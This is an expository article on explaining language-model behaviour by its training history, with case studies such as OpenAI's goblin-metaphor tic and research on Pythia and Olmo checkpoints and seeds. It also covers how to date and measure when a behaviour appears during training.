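# Explaining model behaviour through training history and lineage

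## What it means to explain a behaviour by its history

There are two broad ways to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts of the finished network interact to produce an output. A historical explanation describes when in training the behaviour appeared, what data or objective produced it, and whether the network got it from an earlier model. Most interpretability research, which studies the insides of language models, has focused on mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into six research programmes, only two of which centre on time. One is developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, mainly using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics. The other, interpretability across time, looks for the causes of a model's behaviour.

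People who study training think a model's history adds a good deal to an explanation of its behaviour, even though the final weights determine how it responds to any input. Their reasons are based on how models are made.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, or weight. Large models have billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training program repeatedly shows the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then computes the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. For one token the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the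 phrase "I like my coffee with cream and", which "sugar" might complete. If "sugar" does come next, the loss is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gave it 0.01.

Next the program works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

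$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ updates, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and large models use refinements of it. The gradient depends on $\theta_t$, so the same sentence of training text will generally change a network differently at step 1,000 than at step 100,000. The order of the training data can therefore affect the trained network, and researchers who want to study this effect need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

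The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out the stages of this procedure. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, developers train the network on an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts with the responses it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, known as rollouts, a scoring system assigns each one a reward, and the updates make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers then release the model as downloadable weights or as a service, and often keep training it after release.

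Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a rare case in which the whole training sequence is on record. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the larger version, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning model. The main pretraining run, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 45 of those days. The team then trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens of more selective data and merged them, so even this lineage splits and rejoins. Post-training took about nine days and consisted of SFT, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning. The team produced three kinds of model from the Olmo 3 base models: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.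 The team published the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which companies with proprietary models almost never do.

A model made by further training an earlier model's weights is a descendant of that model, and anyone can make one if the weights are public. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives, and the family spanned five generations, including the original. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantised copies, which store the weights at lower numerical precision, and only two of the eighteen had offspring of their own. A model can also descend from another through text. In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher's outputs, and the student may acquire the teacher's abilities and habits without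 sharing any of its weights.

### Four questions about one habit

The question "Why does it do that?" is ambiguous. In 1963 the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen separated four questions about any behaviour: what triggers and generates it now (mechanism), how the individual acquired it (development), what consequences make it spread or persist (function), and what it descends from (evolution). A bird's song, for example, has one explanation in learning and another in the history of its species, and a full understanding needs both. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applies the same four questions to machines.

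A verbal habit in OpenAI's models shows how much the answers can differ. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A mechanistic answer would identify the internal features that raise the probability of "goblin" when the model is composing a metaphor, and show that suppressing them removes the habit. OpenAI's account is almost entirely about the other three questions and contains no such analysis.

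There is plenty of evidence about how the behaviour developed. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the words clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared reinforcement-learning outputs with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. During training, use of the words grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

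The habit's function, so far as it had one, was to earn that reward. OpenAI wanted playful language, and creature metaphors happened to score well as playful. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted the model to mention goblins. Function and development are more closely linked here than in animals, because the reward that the habit earned also produced the habit.

GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This raises the question of whether it inherited the habit from earlier models. Its SFT data contained many examples that mentioned the creatures. That fits a loop OpenAI describes, where rewarded rollouts containing a tic become fine-tuning data and strengthen the tic.

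The biological scheme fits machines imperfectly. Rahwan and colleagues point out that most animal inheritance involves two parents and one transmission, whereas a single software update can change millions of cars at once, and a designer makes that change for a purpose. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive metadata of models on Hugging Face and found that two fine-tuned siblings tend to resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. Writers also disagree about what counts as a machine's evolution. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes it to mean the incentives that shaped the dominant models. The narrower sense, descent from particular earlier models, is easier to investigate.

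### The case for studying training

Naomi Saphra, the best-known advocate of the historical approach, uses the analogy differently again, comparing training to evolution, though it would count as development in Tinbergen's scheme. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she complains that researchers examine a finished model, find a striking structure and make up a purpose for it. She compares them to the Europeans who for centuries believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honouring a guest. Only the cuckoo's history as a parasite shows that the bird is being tricked.

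The argument for explaining a behaviour by its history is that structures with different pasts can look alike at the end of training. A structure may do what it seems to do, it may be vestigial (useful early on and idle since), it may be a side effect that never did anything, or the model may have needed it as a step towards something else. Experiments on the finished model only partly separate these cases. If an idle component has become entangled with its neighbours, removing it will still do damage, which will make it look important. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview from 2025, Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these seemingly indispensable neurons from forming during training.

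Studying only the finished model can also miss causes that have since disappeared. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a task in which a model must choose between a name repeated in the text and the correct name. Early in training, the models they tested favoured the repeated name for a time, with accuracy below one half, even as their general loss kept falling. In one of these models, the component that later suppresses the repeated name showed little of its mature behaviour at that stage. A study of the final circuit would not have suggested that accuracy had ever dipped.

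Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses another bird to show what counts as good evidence. The prinia, an African species, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. One explanation is that the markings let a bird recognise her own eggs among those of a parasite, the cuckoo finch. Varied evidence favoured this explanation over early naturalists' view that the markings were camouflage. The parasite's favourite hosts have the most individual markings, and markings are more elaborate on continents where parasitism is older. When host species colonise islands without parasites, they gradually lose the patterns.

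Saphra sorts evidence into observational, correlational and causal, and each kind can come from a finished system or from its development. Her test case is a set of components in BERT-type models, which fill in blanked-out words. These components link words according to grammar, for instance a verb to its object, and pruning them hurts performance more than pruning others. Across 25 independently trained models, Saphra and her co-authors found no significant correlation between the strength of this structure and grammatical ability. But when they followed a model through its training, they saw the structure form abruptly about 20,000 steps in and grammatical ability jump straight after. To test whether the structure caused the jump, they then intervened in training. Promoting the structure made the jump happen earlier, and suppressing it left grammatical ability poor throughout.

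Saphra grants that researchers can learn some facts from a finished model alone, and that observing training does not replace experiments. She asks only that when they analyse the final checkpoint, they run the same analysis on several earlier ones.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, propose a more ambitious version in their 2026 position paper, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. The title borrows a film-makers' phrase for leaving mistakes to be fixed in editing. OpenAI did something similar when its image generator DALL-E 2 answered prompts like "CEO" with mostly white men. The company added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which left the model as biased as before. The paper calls for researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, rather than why it gave one particular answer. It proposes three tests of whether this kind of understanding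 is growing, each harder than the last.

The easiest test of a historical explanation is to predict a property of a model before training ends, ideally before it begins. Developers can already do this for loss, which follows regular curves as models and computing budgets grow. A harder test is to notice that a training run is going wrong and correct it, for example by changing the data before the model has memorised sensitive text. The hardest is to design a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in labour statistics. Matching that proportion in the training data does not achieve this, and according to Biderman and colleagues no current method does. They also warn against mistaking the tests for the goal, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict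 well without explaining anything.

The authors answer several objections. Some engineers say that trial and error is enough, but the authors reply that it cannot foresee failures and offers little guidance at the next scale. Others think networks are too complex or too random for theory. The authors respond that partial regularities already predict some outcomes, and that genetics and thermodynamics deal with random processes statistically. They also argue against leaving the research to AI systems, because a research process that nobody understands yields faster iteration without principled control. When people in AI safety say that harm reduction cannot wait, the authors reply that quick fixes are often necessary and that a science of training would supplement them, which concedes most of the objection. The case against pure engineering would be stronger with more successful predictions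 behind it, and the authors themselves call progress uneven, with good results on memorisation and work on fairness barely begun.

### What a historical explanation must supply

Accounts of a model's past are easy to invent after the fact, so they need a standard. A good account should include when the behaviour began, a cause shown by intervention, a source in the data or the model's ancestry, and a prediction. The goblin case meets some of these requirements better than others.

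OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but acknowledges that it may have begun earlier. A release date identifies only which model had the habit, while a series of checkpoints could show when in training it arose and so rule out any later cause.

The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but only circumstantial. The reward favoured creature words, and the habit grew while that reward was in force. An intervention would train the model again, or continue from the same checkpoint, without that reward and with everything else unchanged. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but it gives no figures for what followed. Mentions of creatures fell in March 2026, when the company retired the Nerdy personality, but that shows the effect of withdrawing a prompt and leaves open what training had done.

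The best-supported part is the source, a particular reward followed by particular fine-tuning data. Even here, asking which data caused a behaviour can mean two things. Biderman and colleagues distinguish asking what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again from asking how each example affected this particular model, given the order in which it was trained. The answers can differ because data seen late in training tends to have more influence. An explanation of GPT-5.5's habit may therefore be correct but of little use for understanding another run of the same recipe.

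Biderman and colleagues use a case from Darwin as their model of prediction. In 1862 he examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and inferred that Madagascar must have a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. OpenAI's account implies a similar but smaller prediction, that a later model trained without the reward and on filtered data should mention goblins about as often as models did before the habit developed. GPT-5.5 cannot test this prediction because OpenAI's staff had already seen it mention goblins when the company published the explanation.

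## Choosing checkpoints and repeated training runs

Checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared more precisely than the product launches in the goblin case. An investigator also needs several training runs of the same design to learn whether that timing holds for more than one model. Some developers publish checkpoints, but very few publish repeated runs.

### The public records

Much of the research on how language models develop uses Pythia, a family of ten models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English documents, in 143,000 updates, or steps, of about 2.1 million tokens each. Each has 154 checkpoints: one with the random starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to the end.

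Pythia has a single run at each size. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained the five smallest sizes nine more times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints. The team stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost, and compared its collection with earlier sets of repeated runs:

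| Collection | Sizes (weights) | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias, with the original Pythia runs | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| MultiBERTs (BERT-type models) | one size | 25 | final weights for all; 28 intermediate ones for five runs |
| GPT-2 repeats | 124M, 355M | 10 in all | 600 per run |
| Llama 2 repeats | 7B | 10 | 21 per run, unpublished |

*Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Researchers therefore cannot use Pythia to study when in training a model acquires the abilities that MMLU tests. Ai2 released Olmicro as a successor on 30 November 2026. It has five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. The checkpoints cover pretraining and two shorter stages,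 one on curated data and one that teaches the model to handle long inputs.

Among larger models, Ai2's Olmo series has the fullest record. The first release, *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for looking up which data the model had seen at each step. Olmo 3 extends the record to the end of post-training. According to Ettinger and colleagues, its smaller version, with 7 billion weights, was pretrained for 1,413,814 steps on 5.9 trillion tokens, and two further stages brought the total to 6.05 trillion. Investigators can also download the model after SFT, after preference tuning and in its final form. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses this sequence of checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparable release, a 16-billion-weight model trained on AMD hardware, with public checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement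 learning.

Few checkpoints are available from post-training. A checkpoint after each stage shows which stage changed a behaviour, but finding when it changed within that stage requires more checkpoints. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter assistant has more than most. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses its seven released checkpoints, six of which are 60 steps apart.

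### What outsiders can reconstruct

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls downloadable weights "only the final artifacts" of a development pipeline. With the weights alone, outsiders can examine a model's internals and train it further, but they cannot see how it reached its present state.

The training history of many models is partly public. The makers of Zephyr-7B, for example, started from Mistral's base model and published checkpoints after SFT and after preference tuning, so anyone can check whether one of Zephyr's behaviours predates post-training. If it does, it can be traced back only as far as Mistral's finished base model. Because of this kind of gap, *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count the search agent DR Tulu as fully open. The agent's makers published its training pipeline but started from a model whose pretraining data and recipe are not fully available.

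Outsiders usually have access only to the successive releases of a closed model. They can give each version the same prompts while it remains available, and so establish that a habit grew between two launches. They could have counted goblins this way, but could not have discovered that a reward favoured them, because that evidence was in OpenAI's training data. They also cannot tell from outputs alone whether the company changed the base model, the fine-tuning data, the reward or a hidden instruction, and one release may change all of them. Two consecutive releases may not belong to the same line of training, so the difference between them may not be a step in any model's development.

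### How spacing limits a date

If a behaviour is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, it began somewhere between them, and no analysis of those two checkpoints can narrow the interval further. Developers space checkpoints out to save storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 takes up 64 gigabytes, and saving a copy every 1,000 steps of its main pretraining run takes about 42 terabytes.

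With evenly spaced checkpoints, the window in which a behaviour appeared has a fixed width. With logarithmic spacing, where each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the last, the window grows in proportion to the training so far. Pythia's early checkpoints are logarithmic and the rest are even. If a behaviour is absent at step 256 and present at step 512, the window is about half a billion tokens. From step 1,000 onward, every window is 2.1 billion tokens, which by step 100,000 is 1% of the training so far. Doubling all the way to step 128,000 would need only 19 checkpoints, including the random start, but the last window would span 134 billion tokens, nearly half the run.

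Evenly spaced checkpoints do the most harm early in training. Induction heads are components that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B when A appears again. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that these heads form soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models, which is about step 1,000. The number of tokens per step varies between models, however. In the larger Olmo 3 model, 1,000 steps cover 8.4 billion tokens, according to the checkpoint list in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). If induction heads form there after a similar amount of text, an investigator who starts at step 1,000 will find them already in place. The same list jumps from 50 billion tokens to 500 billion. A behaviour that appears in that gap can be dated only to a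 window of 450 billion tokens, which is 1.5 times the length of Pythia's entire training.

Ai2 has partly dealt with this for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model by publishing a separate set of 37 early checkpoints, which cover the first 76 billion training tokens at intervals of about 2 billion. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses all of them.

Researchers often test only some of the saved checkpoints, because each test takes computing time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. The paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. Van der Wal's team tested abilities at 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, spaced 10,000 steps apart from step 3,000 onward. So when the team reports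 that something settled "around step 10,000", the nearest measurements are at steps 3,000 and 13,000, which are 21 billion tokens apart.

A sensible compromise is to sample densely where change is likely. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses checkpoints whose step count doubles each time for most of Olmo 3's pretraining, then checkpoints 1,000 steps apart just before the stage ends and the data changes. If a developer has saved many checkpoints, an investigator can also use binary search, repeatedly halving the interval in which the behaviour appears. Eight tests are enough to search Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints. This works only if the behaviour appears once and stays. It could miss the temporary preference for repeated names that Dahiya and Blondin found, because the preference could appear and disappear between two tests.

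Checkpoint spacing also limits claims about order. If a component and the ability it supposedly provides are both missing at step 1,000 and both present at the next checkpoint, step 2,000, the checkpoints cannot show which came first.

### How many runs, and what to vary

One run cannot show whether a date belongs to the design or to chance. The number of runs needed depends on how rare an outcome the investigator wants to catch. If a fraction $p$ of runs turns out differently from the rest, the probability that $n$ independent runs include none of them is

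$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in five, the chance of missing the unusual outcome is 33% with five runs and 11% with ten. If $p$ is one in twenty, the chance is 60% with ten runs, and it takes about 80 runs to bring it below 2%. Ten runs are therefore adequate for estimating a typical onset but poor for ruling out exceptions.

"Seed" means different things in different papers, so its meaning needs checking in any paper that reports several. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the three seeds change the test passages but not the model, so they measure noise in the test. In PolyPythias, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the data. The software shuffles whole documents before packing them into training sequences, so each run sees sequences that no other run sees, not just the same sequences in a new order. Ten such runs show how much outcomes vary, but not whether the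 starting weights or the data are responsible. To separate the two, van der Wal's team also released six runs at 160 million weights, three that vary only the data and three that vary only the starting weights.

A crossed design separates the effects of starting weights and data order more cleanly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) combined each of five sets of starting weights with each of three data orders, giving 15 models for each of 18 settings. Training this many models is practical only because they are tiny. Runs also can't be matched by seed number across model sizes, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in a small network and a large one.

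Whether a difference between runs counts as noise depends on what the investigator wants to explain. Biderman and colleagues point out that anyone who averages over seeds has decided, often without saying so, that seed-specific details are not part of the explanation. That is reasonable when the subject is a training recipe, but someone investigating one deployed model may care about those details, because users only interact with the model from that run.

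### How far development repeats

Across the 50 PolyPythias training runs, models of the same size reached similar test accuracy at similar points in training, and most of the improvement came after step 1,000. Measures of how much grammatical and semantic information the models represented also followed nearly the same course at every size, with average correlations between sizes of 0.94 or higher.

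Individual answers repeat less well. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs pick the same answer on about 62% of questions. The researchers suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at first, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

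Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked beneath the answers at the probabilities. They took five runs of each PolyPythias size and measured how similar the runs' predictions for the next token were:

$$\text{convergence} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x} p_{\theta}(x \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta}(x \mid s)}{p_{\theta'}(x \mid s)}\right]$$

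Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two runs, $s$ is the preceding text and $x$ ranges over the possible next tokens. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two runs give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. A rise in convergence therefore means the runs are becoming more alike.

The study found four phases in training. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so the runs are alike. From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike as they learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they begin to use context in different ways and quickly become less alike. After that they slowly grow alike again, faster in larger models. The smallest models end up about as far apart as they began. The loss falls throughout, so during the third phase the runs get better at predicting text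 even as their predictions differ more.

The first three phases take up 1.4% of training. If Pythia's checkpoints had been saved only every 1,000 steps, they would have missed the first two. MultiBERTs has such a gap, with no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so Fehlauer and colleagues could confirm only the last two phases there. The boundaries they report for Pythia fall on checkpoints whose step numbers double each time, so they are accurate only to about a factor of two.

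Agreement between seeds also doesn't show what causes the timing. The slow return to similarity starts at about the time induction heads form, and the authors suggest that these heads may stabilise training. But Pythia's learning rate also peaks around then, at roughly step 2,000, after a gradual rise from the start of training. Every seed follows the same learning-rate schedule, so the timing would be equally consistent across seeds whether the schedule or the data caused it. The authors acknowledge that the schedule may have affected their results.

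During training, runs come to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but they finish further apart on rare tokens than they started. A single run is therefore a poor basis for the history of a behaviour that depends on unusual words.

Two PolyPythias runs, both at the largest size of 410 million weights, had sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. Van der Wal's team tracked summary measures of the weights, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a statistical model that sorted checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, never made the usual move to the next, and later fell back to an earlier one. They departed from the normal sequence long before their accuracy dropped.

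The same analysis shows how much the timing of changes varied between runs. At 160 million weights, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in every run, but given the spacing of the checkpoints, this shows only that every run changed within the same 1,000 steps. The later changes varied by 800 to 1,600 steps. At 410 million weights, even without the outliers, the first change came on average at step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 22,600. This seems to conflict with Fehlauer's finding that larger models end up more alike. However, this analysis measured weights while Fehlauer's measured predictions, and runs can reach similar predictions even if their weights develop differently. Fehlauer's five runs at this size also include one of the outliers. Neither study includes models above 410 million weights, so it is unclear whether timing becomes more or less regular in models of the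 size people use.

### The algorithm stays while its parts change

Tigges's team asked whether the mechanism behind an ability persists as training continues. They searched Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights for circuits, small sets of connected components that carry out a task. In their best-studied task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the test is whether it prefers "Mary" as the next word. The components of this circuit are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others then steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the probability of the repeated one.

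Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another, which supplied the next item in a sequence (Friday after Thursday), lost that function towards the end of training just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

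Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had persisted by disabling the heads responsible for each step at successive checkpoints. They compared the resulting damage with that from disabling every component that could have fed into the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of this total damage, and the heads that do the final copying and suppressing accounted for more than 70%. These shares did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles. Larger models used much the same algorithm, although the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the others had.

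This is good evidence for stability over time and fairly good evidence for stability across sizes. With only one run per size, however, the team could not directly test stability across seeds. The tasks are also simple enough for small models to solve, and harder tasks may allow several different algorithms.

### Runs that split into groups

When training data fits more than one rule, runs of the same design can learn different rules. Li's team trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither, so both counting and nesting rules fit the data. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new examples of this kind. The team then tested strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

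One group of models accepted these strings, and so had learned to count, while another rejected them and had learned nesting. A third, smaller group based its answers only on the first bracket, a shortcut it did not use on familiar strings. Models with two or three layers could learn either counting or nesting, depending on the settings and the seed. Some one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier behaved like the first-bracket group, and a history of the ordinary test score would not have shown this or the differences between the groups.

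Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same kind of split in larger samples. They trained models with 200 random seeds at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. In a task of turning statements into questions, most six-layer models applied the correct grammatical rule every time, while some applied a wrong one every time. The average over such runs is not typical of any of them, and it can rise smoothly as models grow even though each run either has the skill or lacks it. The split remains when scores are continuous, so it does not come from using a pass mark.

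For language models of realistic size, Zhao's team used a substitute for repeated training that takes less compute. They took a finished model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text with 10% exam questions mixed in. Of 80 repeats, some learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and the rest scored near zero, but the runs' general loss did not divide this way. With 1.5 billion weights, all the repeats learned the format. Chance can therefore decide what a model relearns, but the experiment probably understates how much complete runs would differ, because the repeats started with mostly the same weights.

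When only some runs acquire a behaviour, a single average onset is misleading. Zhao and colleagues report the share of runs that succeed separately from the performance of those runs. Onset dates need to be reported the same way, with the number of runs that acquired the behaviour given separately from when those runs acquired it.

### Choosing the level of description

These results are compatible if we specify whether each history describes a behaviour, an algorithm or a component. "Pythia models learn to pick the right name after a few billion tokens" describes a behaviour, "they do it by suppressing the repeated name" describes an algorithm, and "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" describes a component. The claim about head 6 was true of one model for about 26 billion tokens. Biderman's team argues that theories should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs, but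 in the bracket models even the algorithm sometimes differed between runs.

Researchers should state whether a training history is meant to hold for behaviour, algorithms or individual components, and then test it at that level on several runs. For example, matching test scores cannot support a claim that runs learn the same algorithm, and the claim can still be true if an attention head appears in a different layer in each run. A single run is enough for a claim about one model, but the training step at which something appeared in that run should not be presented as a property of the training recipe.

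The rule is expensive to follow for large models, and few people will repeat the 45 days of pretraining behind the larger Olmo 3. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight processors, so a university laboratory could train it with ten different seeds in under two weeks and save its own checkpoints during the first thousand steps.

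## Dating when a behaviour appears

An investigator with checkpoints from several runs can date a behaviour by defining it, choosing a score that responds to it and little else, and computing that score at every checkpoint. The onset is the interval in which the score first rises above what a model without the behaviour would get. The investigator should also date a control, a similar behaviour that would show the same rise if the cause were general improvement or a quirk of the test. A poor score can make a gradual change look sudden or miss an ability the model already has.

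### Choosing a score

Training loss is the easiest measure to plot, but it averages over all tokens and therefore all skills. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 2. The average loss falls by only 0.003, which is hard to notice on a curve that is already falling. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a smooth loss curve is not evidence against abrupt changes.

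Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and tracked the loss on a million individual tokens, each in its own context. The average loss fell smoothly, even though the loss on single tokens often dropped or rose suddenly.

Many good scores are differences between two measurements. For example, to measure how much a model gains from earlier text, researchers subtract its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. General competence affects both losses, so it largely cancels out. According to Barez and colleagues, this score changes abruptly during the short stretch of training when induction heads form, while the ordinary loss curve has only a small bump there.

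Other scores compare a model's preferences with a standard. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* measures how strongly a model prefers the right form of a word. In Pythia, this preference began to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, by which time the right form was 30 to 35 times as probable. Trott describes a test of whether a model represents "lamb" differently in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", to the extent that people judge the meanings different. All the models tested began to separate such meanings at about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens.

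### From scores to an interval

A score above chance at one checkpoint may be luck. On 1,000 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will average 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so any score up to about 28% is consistent with guessing. With 100 questions the limit is about 34%. An investigator who tests all 154 Pythia checkpoints should expect three or four scores above the limit even if the model never learns the task, so the first such score is weak evidence of learning. Requiring the score to stay above the limit at later checkpoints is safer. Recalculating the date on resampled questions shows how much it depends on the particular test, and repeating the analysis on training runs with other seeds shows how much it depends on the run.

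Chang and colleagues use a different rule, which they call the age of acquisition. They fit a smooth curve to the loss on one token and find the step at which it first gets halfway from chance to its lowest point:

$$s_{\text{half}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{chance}} + s_{\min})$$

Here $s$ is surprisal, the loss in bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits. If the curve for a token eventually falls to 3.6 bits, the token's age of acquisition is the step at which the curve passes 9.6 bits. This is the midpoint of learning, so it comes later than the onset. Papers that use different rules will therefore give different dates for the same behaviour.

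The halfway rule also assigns dates to things a model never learns. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 improbable tokens with very early ages of acquisition and found that 96% of them never improved on chance by more than 5%. The rule had dated a slight dip in their curves near the start of training. An investigator can avoid this by requiring a minimum improvement before assigning a date.

These ages were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.84 between runs. Token frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation. A control behaviour should therefore involve words about as common as those in the behaviour of interest. Otherwise the behaviour with rarer words will probably appear later for that reason alone.

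### When a smooth change looks sudden

Suppose a task has a 20-token answer and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then for an answer of $L$ tokens

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} = L(1-p)$$

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact-match accuracy |
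|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Under exact-match scoring, a model seems to learn nothing while its per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.80, and then seems to acquire the skill all at once between 0.90 and 0.99. A small test makes this worse, because a model that gets none of 100 questions right could still have a true exact-match accuracy of nearly 3%, which corresponds to getting 84% of tokens right.

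Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that an ability can seem to appear suddenly as models get larger because of how it is measured. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models, present in large ones and impossible to predict by extrapolation. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic. The share of fully correct answers jumped with size, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. More test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance.

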